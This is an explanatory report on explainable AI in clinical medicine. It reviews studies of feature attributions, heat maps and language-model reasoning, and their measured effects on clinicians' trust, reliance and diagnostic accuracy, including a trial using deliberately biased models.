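Another method could divide the same prediction differently, by starting from the full 40% and removing each input in turn. Without lactate the risk falls to 15%, and without age it falls to 25%, so lactate would get 25 points and age 15. Neither answer is wrong, because the two methods measure slightly different things. With many inputs, two methods may disagree about which finding matters most. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), based on interviews with 14 Australian critical care experts,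 is one of the first studies of how clinicians react when methods disagree. A nurse who sees only one of the lists cannot know that another method would have produced a different one.

The Shapley values help a doctor spot a score that is based mainly on one doubtful measurement, like the reading from the slipping blood pressure cuff. But there are three questions the doctor can't use them to answer.

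First, the 20 points reflect correlation, not necessarily cause, so lowering the lactate might not reduce the patient's risk by 20 points. High lactate is often a sign of another problem, such as a severe infection, and a drug that lowered the lactate without treating the infection might do nothing for the patient. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model was also a correlation of this kind.

The doctor also can't tell from the values what to do. One participant in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* was discussing an antidepressant for Janet, a patient who takes aspirin, and wanted to know whether her risk of bleeding outweighed the risk of weight gain or higher blood pressure from an alternative. The answer has to come from evidence about the treatments, as with the breast cancer patient's choice of operation.

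Finally, the values don't show what happened to similar patients. Some of the Toronto clinicians were curious which treatments such patients had received and how they had fared. Even a system designed to find similar patients would need a definition of "similar", since two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared attribution with two alternatives. They gave 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems five synthetic cases of ward patients at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. A neural network had made the predictions from 55 inputs. For each case, the participants saw three explanations in random order. In one example these were roughly as follows:

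- *Attribution*: the oxygen the patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission raised the risk far more than the average input did.
- *Counterfactual*: with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure, the patient would drop out of the 5% at highest risk.
- *Rule*: if lactate is above 1.4, breathing rate above 20, heart rate above 92 and the patient is on extra oxygen, the patient will almost certainly stay in that 5%, whatever the other values are.

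The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which, like SHAP, compares the patient with a baseline. After each explanation, the participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The average rating for whether the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction was 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for the counterfactual and 0.30 for the rule. Attribution also scored highest for understanding the model and for being easy to understand. The differences were small and agreement was weak, since +1 meant only "I agree somewhat". About three quarters of the participants wanted to see just the few most important inputs, and nearly half wanted more than one type of explanation together.

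In all five cases, the model had flagged a patient whom an expert clinician also considered high risk, so the participants never saw an explanation of a false alarm, where more trust would have been a bad result. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures are self-reported and that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

Clinicians don't always prefer attribution. The perfusionists in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, who run the heart-lung machine during operations, preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or a counterfactual example. One liked that the tree left room to make their own decisions. A tree suits their work because they have to choose between actions during an operation. A list of influential findings is better suited to someone who has just received an unexpected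 alarm.

Patients may want different explanations than clinicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations based on causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. This may be because asking what would have to be different is close to asking what one can change. However, a counterfactual about a model's score, like a Shapley value, is not a treatment plan.

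### What 39 experts rated as critical

Kyrimi and colleagues tried to settle what a good explanation is with a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire and the organisers revise it for another round based on the answers. The team invited 135 people and 39 took part: 7 in the first round only, 14 in the second only and 18 in both. Most were clinicians or developers, and a smaller group studied explanation in fields such as psychology, philosophy or law. None of the 17 regulators invited replied, and the study did not include patients.

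In the first round, the experts objected to the published definitions because an explanation depends on who needs it and why. The organisers then proposed a looser definition, roughly that an explanation is an output that helps users achieve their purpose. In the second round, 69% rated their agreement with it at 5 or 6 out of 7, but some complained that it was vague and hardly distinguished an explanation from a prediction. The organisers used these comments to write a final definition, which the experts didn't vote on. It defines an explanation as a tool for understanding a model's workings, purpose and output.

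The experts also rated the importance of 18 attributes. Kyrimi and colleagues called an attribute critical if at least 80% of the experts gave it 5 or more out of 7. Nine passed:

| Attribute | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose aware | Fits the reason for wanting an explanation | 97% |
| Comprehensible | Clear to the user | 94% |
| Informative | Fills the gap in the user's knowledge | 94% |
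| User aware | Fits the user's needs and abilities | 91% |
| Domain aware | Uses the terms of the field | 91% |
| Communicates uncertainty | Tells the user how certain the prediction is | 91% |
| Context aware | Bears on the decision at hand | 88% |
| Faithful | Matches how the system turns inputs into outputs | 84% |
| Objective | Leaves little to subjective interpretation | 81% |

Faithfulness ranked second to last, despite the danger of explanations that are convincing but false. The list is also of little use for building a system, because almost everyone wants explanations to be comprehensible, and the experts didn't have to choose between attributes that conflict, such as being simple enough for a busy nurse and being faithful to a model with 55 inputs.

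"Interactive" got 75% and "causal" 72%, so both were rated only desirable. The percentages match the 32 people who answered in the second round, so "interactive" fell two votes short of critical and "causal" three. The experts thought the need for interaction depended on the user and the situation. They doubted that a causal explanation was always feasible, and the developers in particular pointed out that many models contain no causal information to report. The low rating for "causal" therefore partly reflected what developers can deliver, as well as what clinicians need. Kyrimi and colleagues conclude that causality should count as critical wherever it is possible.

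When the experts compared actual explanations of two medical cases, many asked for more interaction, including being able to request further information or ask what would happen if something changed. They also wanted suggestions for action and details of the training data. Someone might rate interaction as optional on a form and then miss it when they have a question about a real explanation. Similarly, the clinicians in Trondheim discovered what they wanted only when they had a prediction in front of them. "Evaluative", the term for evidence that supports or refutes the user's own judgement, got only 66%, although Hanne found something close to this useful.

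### Liking an explanation and being influenced by it

All these studies record what people say about explanations, but *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) shows that this can be a poor guide to what explanations do. 86 intensive care doctors each used a computer to prescribe doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For some patients, they saw only the case. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation of which inputs had mattered.

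The AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations also did not correlate with whether the explanations affected their prescriptions. A hospital deciding whether to buy the version with explanations would therefore have learned very little about their effect on prescribing by asking these doctors.

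The explanations may still be useful. A doctor may want a reason to discuss with a colleague or a patient, and a dosing task on a computer doesn't measure that. More influence wouldn't necessarily have been better either, because an explanation should make doctors follow good suggestions more and bad ones less, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments, and it reports their effect on diagnosis separately.

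### The questions clinicians ask

The questions from the interviews and tests are still fairly consistent. The table groups them by the three needs and shows which can be answered with a feature attribution.

| Need | Question | Raised in | Does an attribution answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical terms | Which findings drove this prediction? | Tonekaboni and colleagues | Yes, relative to a chosen baseline |
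| Clinical terms | What did the model see in the video? | Sporsem and colleagues | Partly: it can show where to look |
| Clinical terms | What should I do about this output? | Mingels and Penders | No |
| Unknown conditions | How certain is the model about this patient? | Kyrimi and colleagues | No |
| Unknown conditions | Which similar patients has the model seen before? | Tonekaboni and colleagues | No |
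| Limits | What did the model not take into account? | Tonekaboni and colleagues | No, it covers only the inputs the model had |
| Limits | Which patients supplied the training data? | Kyrimi and colleagues | No |

The two questions about unknown conditions address the problem only indirectly. A model can report high certainty when a patient has a disease it wasn't trained on, as in the example of the mole classifier and the fungal infection. No question in the table is directly about whether the patient might have something that isn't among the model's possible answers. This may be because researchers typically show clinicians a system and a patient who fits it. A doctor who sees a 76% risk of cerebral palsy will naturally ask whether the number is right, but may not think to ask whether the child has a different disorder that the model can't identify.

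## Heat-map explanations tested with a deliberately biased AI

The graph in Trondheim helped because it led specialists to a few seconds of video they could judge for themselves. Developers hope heat maps will do the same for medical images by colouring the areas that most affected a model's output. If the colour falls on something irrelevant, a doctor could conclude that the model relies on a shortcut and disregard its output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by showing clinicians the output of deliberately biased models.

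The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

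According to the medical news site MDedge, the first two of the nine cases came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions were from a standard model and three from a biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the trial, describes one of the biased models. The team had trained it to predict a patient's age from the X-ray but told clinicians that it predicted pneumonia. It gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. In one example, the heat map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who did not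 have pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

The table shows accuracy without AI and how it changed in each condition. The 95% confidence intervals give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 68.3% to 77.8% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
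| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased models (three cases, three diagnoses each), so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. The heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heat maps did not mitigate the harm. That is more definite than the interval supports, since the heat maps could have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Still, a hospital can't count on heat maps as a safeguard when they might have no effect.

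A biased prediction also did about four times as much harm as a standard one did good. On these averages, AI without heat maps would lower accuracy overall once more than about 20% of its predictions were biased like this:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20

With heat maps, the same calculation gives 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. Both figures are rough, and the gap between them may be due to chance.

### How a heat map is made

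An X-ray is a grid of numbers that give each pixel's brightness. A network calculates a score *y* for a disease such as pneumonia from this grid. *Saliency-Bench* defines a heat map as a second grid of the same height and width, calculated from the image and the model.

*Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* traces gradient-based heat maps back to a method that calculates the derivative of the output with respect to the image. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, with brightness *x*(*i*, *j*), the value on the heat map is:

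M(i, j) = |∂y / ∂x(i, j)|

Suppose the score is 2.00, and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises it to 2.03. The gradient is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3, so this pixel gets a strong colour. If brightening another pixel leaves the score at 2.00, its gradient is 0 and it gets no colour. The procedure that trains the network can also calculate all the gradients in one pass, so the software doesn't have to try every pixel separately. The resulting maps are often speckled. To reduce this, a variant called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages their maps.

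Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works with larger patterns. The early layers of an image network respond to simple things such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex patterns. A late layer contains many feature maps, each of which is a coarse grid that records how strongly one pattern is present in each region of the image. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map *A*ₖ a weight, which is the average effect on the score of strengthening that pattern:

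αₖ = average of ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j) over all regions

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map(i, j) = max(0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …)

An invented example network has two feature maps and four regions. For the first feature map, the gradients in the four regions are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so its weight is 0.5. For the second, all four gradients are −1, so its weight is −1.

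| Region | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | 0.5 × pattern 1 − pattern 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Lower left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The software enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, so the doctor sees a bright patch at the upper left and a fainter one below it. The right side stays blank because the evidence there, though the strongest in the image, counted against pneumonia.

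The map also doesn't show what pattern 1 is. The colours would be the same whether it was fluid in the lung, the edge of a rib or a letter that a radiographer placed on the image. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes Cynthia Rudin's complaint that heat maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking".

### Why the heat maps did not expose the bias

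The maps in the trial showed that the model was using bones. But to benefit from this, a clinician had to notice the colour on the bones, realise that a good pneumonia model would not depend on them, and disregard the prediction. The maps didn't indicate age, so the clinician also had to work out why the model was using the bones. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour blames the need to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

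AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, so they had no particular reason to look for such a fault. Colour on a rib can also have an innocent explanation. Ribs overlap the lungs on an X-ray, so the network might have responded to the lung behind the rib. A clinician who has seen only a few heat maps can't tell whether this one is unusual.

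Even a clinician who spots the bias learns nothing new about the patient. An 85-year-old may well have pneumonia, so the model's conclusion can be right even though its basis is wrong. The clinician has to go back to the symptoms and laboratory results and try to ignore the model's number, which may be difficult. At best, a perfectly understood heat map could in this case restore the accuracy the clinician had without AI.

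A warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in people over 80 would have been easier to use than a heat map, because the patient's age is in the notes and the clinician wouldn't have to interpret the image. But someone has to discover the bias before writing the warning, and heat maps may be more useful for that. A developer can compare hundreds of maps and notice that they repeatedly highlight the bones, whereas a clinician in this trial saw only three maps from a biased model.

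### Testing heat maps without clinicians

Some heat maps barely depend on the model they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that several kinds of heat map looked similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

The team proposed two tests. The first compares the heat map from a trained network with one from a network of the same design whose weights are random. The random network has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the method isn't revealing what the trained network learned. The second compares the heat map from a network trained on correctly labeled images with one from a network trained on images with shuffled labels.

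*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a gradual version of the first test that randomises layers one at a time, from the output back to the input. The plain gradient map changed a great deal. SmoothGrad's map also changed but still showed some outlines. A method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value showed the outline of a bird throughout, probably because the multiplication puts the picture back into the map, whatever the gradients are.

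Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did worse. The first filters the gradients on their way back through the network, and the second combines that method with Grad-CAM. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), neither method's maps depended on the model's parameters or its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed. It also notes that some numerical measures detected a difference between maps that looked nearly the same to a person, so whether a method passes can depend on how one compares the maps.

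*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned the tests themselves, showing that their results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, even a random network may produce a map that highlights the object. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps highlighted the object that mattered to each network and looked different from the random network's maps. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

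Researchers still use the original test on new methods. The method in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) passed, because randomising the network changed the maps substantially. But passing is only a minimum requirement. The biased pneumonia model's maps would probably pass too, since they reflected what the model had learned, yet they didn't protect anyone from its bias.

Saporta and colleagues took another approach in 2022, comparing heat maps for chest X-rays with what radiologists marked. According to ScienceBlog's *Common approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating problems such as lung lesions and enlarged heart structures. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* appears to describe the same comparison, in which Grad-CAM performed best of seven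 methods but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

This result has two possible causes. The map may be at fault, colouring the wrong place when the network had used the lesion. Or the network may have used something else, in which case the map was faithful and the radiologists' markings are the wrong standard. A faithful map of the biased pneumonia model would score badly on this test, while a false map that coloured the lungs would score well. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures whether a map can direct a doctor to an abnormality, not whether it shows what the network used.

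A more direct test of faithfulness is to show the network only the highlighted part of an image and measure how much of its original prediction returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this with chest X-rays. On a summary score where higher is better, Grad-CAM got 0.594, while revealing random parts of the image got 0.683. The paper recommends caution about the score because it contradicted both a visual inspection and a related measure. Random pixels from all over an X-ray may preserve more of its general appearance than one intact patch. Grad-CAM can therefore be the best of seven methods on one test and worse than a random selection on another, so a hospital that reads about only one of these tests will be misled.

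### Trials with other results

A trial of whether explanations help needs to compare a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation. Otherwise the prediction may account for the whole improvement. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose significantly with the prediction, from 82.5% to 87.7%, but the further rise to 88.5% with the map could easily be chance.

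*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists reached 96.7% accuracy on 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and 99.9% with it, and took about 25% less time when they used it. However, they always read the images without the maps first, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time because they had already seen each image. Radiologists can also see from a coloured patch that the model has found something, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI's opinion.

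Hatherley and colleagues cite stronger evidence for heat maps. In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black-box system alone. They were more likely to follow the system's correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones. Explanations should help doctors do both, but the biased-AI trial found no clear sign that they did.

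The difference may lie in what the doctors had to check. When a heat map highlights a supposed lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether a lesion is there. Looking at the bones could not expose the biased pneumonia model's error in this way, because the bones were there and might have looked old. The model's error was treating them as evidence of pneumonia.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a more recent trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each examined 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions explained by annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases.

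Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A clinician who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. But this compares explained AI with no AI, so despite the title of Yesil's article, the figure doesn't show what the annotations added to the prediction. Participants rated the annotated version as more useful than plain predictions, but the dosing experiment with intensive care doctors showed that such ratings don't show whether an explanation changed anyone's decisions.

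The trial's main finding was that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, is named after this finding. The AI's 80% accuracy affects this result, because each clinician had four times as many opportunities to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. With a less accurate model, over-reliance could well have been the bigger problem. Still, an explanation can help by persuading a sceptical doctor to accept correct advice, as well as by exposing an error.

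The strongest recent evidence against explanations is an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a trade report from HospiMedica, clinicians performed best and were better at resisting incorrect AI advice when they saw only the prediction, without an explanation. Seeing an explanation before forming their own view made them rely on the AI more.

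The form of an explanation can also matter. In one experiment, 220 American physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the important area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the proposed disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes gave the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw comparison images. When it was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to establish a difference between the groups. Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was correct. The boxes may therefore have raised accuracy mainly by raising trust, which helps only when the advice is good. Radiologists drew the boxes, so heat maps from a real model might have worked less well. The experiment also had no group without explanations.

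Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied sleep recordings rather than images. Eight professionals marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in recordings of brain activity. They worked without AI, with a black-box model, or with a transparent version that highlighted the influential parts of the signal. The AI helped either from the start or as a check after they had finished their own marking. When used as a final check, the transparent version improved the detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% compared with the black box.

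Eight people is a small sample, and the transparent version also displayed the model's confidence and decision threshold, either of which might have helped more than the highlighting. Kraft and colleagues also scored participants against the clinical standard they had used to train the model, so participants who came to agree with the model would tend to score better even where that standard was doubtful.

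### Are explanations a false hope?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions. Hatherley and colleagues set out the critics' case and answer it.

The critics mainly argue that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does. Rudin goes further and says that they must be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. This argument proves that an explanation can't be both complete and simpler than the model, but not that a partial explanation has to be false. A heat map showing that the bones affected a pneumonia score leaves out nearly everything about the network, but what it shows can be true and important.

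Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point, using the same comparison to scientific models as Holm. They also argue that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people, since experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgements, and doctors rely on those reasons anyway. This comparison overlooks that a doctor can question a colleague but not a heat map. If a colleague pointed to a patient's collar bone and said "pneumonia", the doctor would ask what the collar bone had to do with it.

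The heat maps in the biased-AI trial correctly showed that the model relied on bones, but they still didn't clearly help. This result supports the critics' conclusion more than their main argument, which is that explanations fail because they are unfaithful. More faithful maps would probably not have solved the problem. The critics' better argument is that explaining an output doesn't justify it, since even a perfect account of why a model predicted pneumonia doesn't show that the patient has it.

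Hatherley and colleagues accept this limit. They suggest combining explanations with information about who designed the system, how reliable it is, what data its makers used and which cases it handles badly. But much of this information could help a doctor without a heat map, as the warning about patients over 80 would, so their suggestion does little to defend heat maps in particular.

Their claim that explanations can make clinicians more accurate is modest, and the study by Senoner and colleagues supports it. The neurosurgeons' results and the *Nature Medicine* study show that this benefit is far from guaranteed. The evidence that heat maps protect against a biased model is even weaker. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the opposite danger, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. The charge of false hope is therefore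 fair when a hospital or regulator expects heat maps to reveal a model's errors, but too sweeping if it means that heat maps can never help a radiologist find a lesion.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Ghassemi also co-wrote with many others, argues that researchers should move from post-hoc explanation to verification, in which experts in the field test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. It accepts that explanation tools help find faults during development. Hospitals could follow this advice and still show heat maps to radiologists, since verifying a system beforehand doesn't show a radiologist which part of a particular scan to examine again.

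Hospitals that do show explanations may be able to reduce over-reliance by changing when doctors see them. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians record their own judgement first, or wait 30 seconds before the AI's recommendation appears. This fits with the *Nature Medicine* study, in which the sleep professionals benefited most from the transparent version when they used it to check finished work. But checking afterwards took longer, and most preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

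## Written reasoning from a language model, tested on radiologists

A heat map can show a radiologist where a model found something, but not what it found or why that suggests a particular disease. A language model can put both into words. These models learn to predict text, and many now accept images too, so a doctor can ask one for a diagnosis and the reasons for it. The answer reads much like a colleague's reasoning, which makes it easier to understand than a heat map and perhaps easier to believe.

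Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on whether such reasoning helps, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The team, from LMU Munich, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Bayreuth, recruited 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short case description and one or two CT or MRI scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The advice came from an early 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which is much weaker than 2026 models.

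The radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups:

- *No AI* (24 people).
- *Diagnosis only* (24): a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- *Differential diagnosis* (30): five possible diseases in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
- *Step-by-step reasoning* (23): one diagnosis and the findings that support it, about 190 words on average.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had a melanoma that had started inside the eye. The step-by-step answer named this disease. The diagnosis-only answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The differential diagnosis listed five suggestions, with another type of metastatic cancer first and no melanoma.

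The table shows how much more accurate each group was than the group without AI.

| Group | Accuracy of the model alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first suggestion), 80% (any of the five) | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

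The paper's abstract gives the largest gain as "12.2%", which the results section and LMU Munich's press release, *Medical diagnoses* (2026), show to be percentage points. That is between two and three more correct diagnoses for every 20 patients. If radiologists without AI were right 60% of the time (an invented figure), a rise of 12.2 percentage points would take them to 72%, while a relative rise of 12.2% would take them to 67%.

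### How much of the gain came from the reasoning

In the fairer comparison, with the diagnosis-only group, step-by-step reasoning had an advantage of 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

Even this comparison is confounded, because the different prompts also changed the model's answers. The model diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when prompted for step-by-step reasoning, and 15 when prompted for only a diagnosis. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if it changed every radiologist's answer on that patient from wrong to right.

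Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the diagnosis-only group (interval 1.1 to 2.5). Second, they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Here the reasoning had no significant effect on accuracy, which was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with diagnosis only, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight patients, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The team also points out that the restriction removes the patients for whom AI made the biggest difference. For those patients, however, it is hardest to separate the effect of the reasoning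 from the effect of a better answer.

The team also measured adherence, the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. When the model gave a differential diagnosis, only its first of five suggestions counted as its diagnosis.

| Model's diagnosis | Model's explanation | Diagnosis only | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
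| Correct | Incorrect | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31% of the time when they saw almost no reasoning.

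The advantage over diagnosis only came almost entirely from cases where the model was right. Suppose radiologists followed 92% of correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 89% with diagnosis only, which fits the table. The share of all cases in which the model was right and the radiologist agreed is then:

step-by-step reasoning: 0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 74%

diagnosis only: 0.75 × 0.89 ≈ 67%

The difference of about 7 points accounts for nearly all of the advantage. Roughly two thirds of that difference comes from the model diagnosing one more patient correctly, and the rest comes from radiologists agreeing slightly more often with correct diagnoses.

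The radiologists also probably did not check the reasoning closely. When the model's diagnosis was correct, they followed it about as often with a faulty explanation (94.0%) as with a sound one (90.8%). Spitzer and colleagues note that the correctness of the explanation had little influence on whether radiologists followed the model. They also report that the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Anything that makes doctors agree with such a model more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they have examined its explanations.

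The reasoning itself may therefore have added between zero and about seven points. A few points seems most likely, but each of these groups had about two dozen people, so chance differences in skill could also produce a gap of that size.

The poor result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, since doctors use this format themselves. The format also resembles Tim Miller's proposal that systems should give evidence for and against several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diseases that are not on it. In the melanoma case, the right answer was missing from the list. The experiment is not a fair test of Miller's idea, because the format ranked its suggestions and labelled the first one the best fit, which he advises against.

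### Why text misled other readers

An earlier study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), found that written explanations made people rely on AI too much. In it, 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read X-rays, but were not specialist radiologists, each judged 80 chest X-rays. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time in every condition, which avoids the confound in the radiologist experiment.

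Overall, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants liked text best. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both made the same predictions.

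Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example by describing a real shadow in the right place but attributing it to the wrong disease. Accurate explanations of wrong diagnoses misled participants the most, making them 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation.

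This helps to reconcile the two studies, because the step-by-step group in the radiologist experiment never saw that combination. Whenever the model's diagnosis was wrong, its reasoning also contained errors, which a radiologist might notice. The model misdiagnosed only four patients, so the experiment provides little evidence of how radiologists would react to a wrong diagnosis with accurate supporting facts.

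Expertise probably matters too. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study from August 2026 in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from a language model. Better written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but multiplied the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 1.71. Greater expertise roughly halved those odds (odds ratio 0.54). In one case, the model suggested a synovial sarcoma when the woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, which is rare but benign-sounding. The rationale correctly described the mass's location and appearance on the scan, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

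AI explanations are most likely to mislead people without medical training. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested them on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. This appears to be an earlier version of the *Nature Medicine* study in which clinicians did best with the prediction alone. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Xu's department, explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but also made them more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong. This effect was much weaker in people with clinical training but did not disappear.

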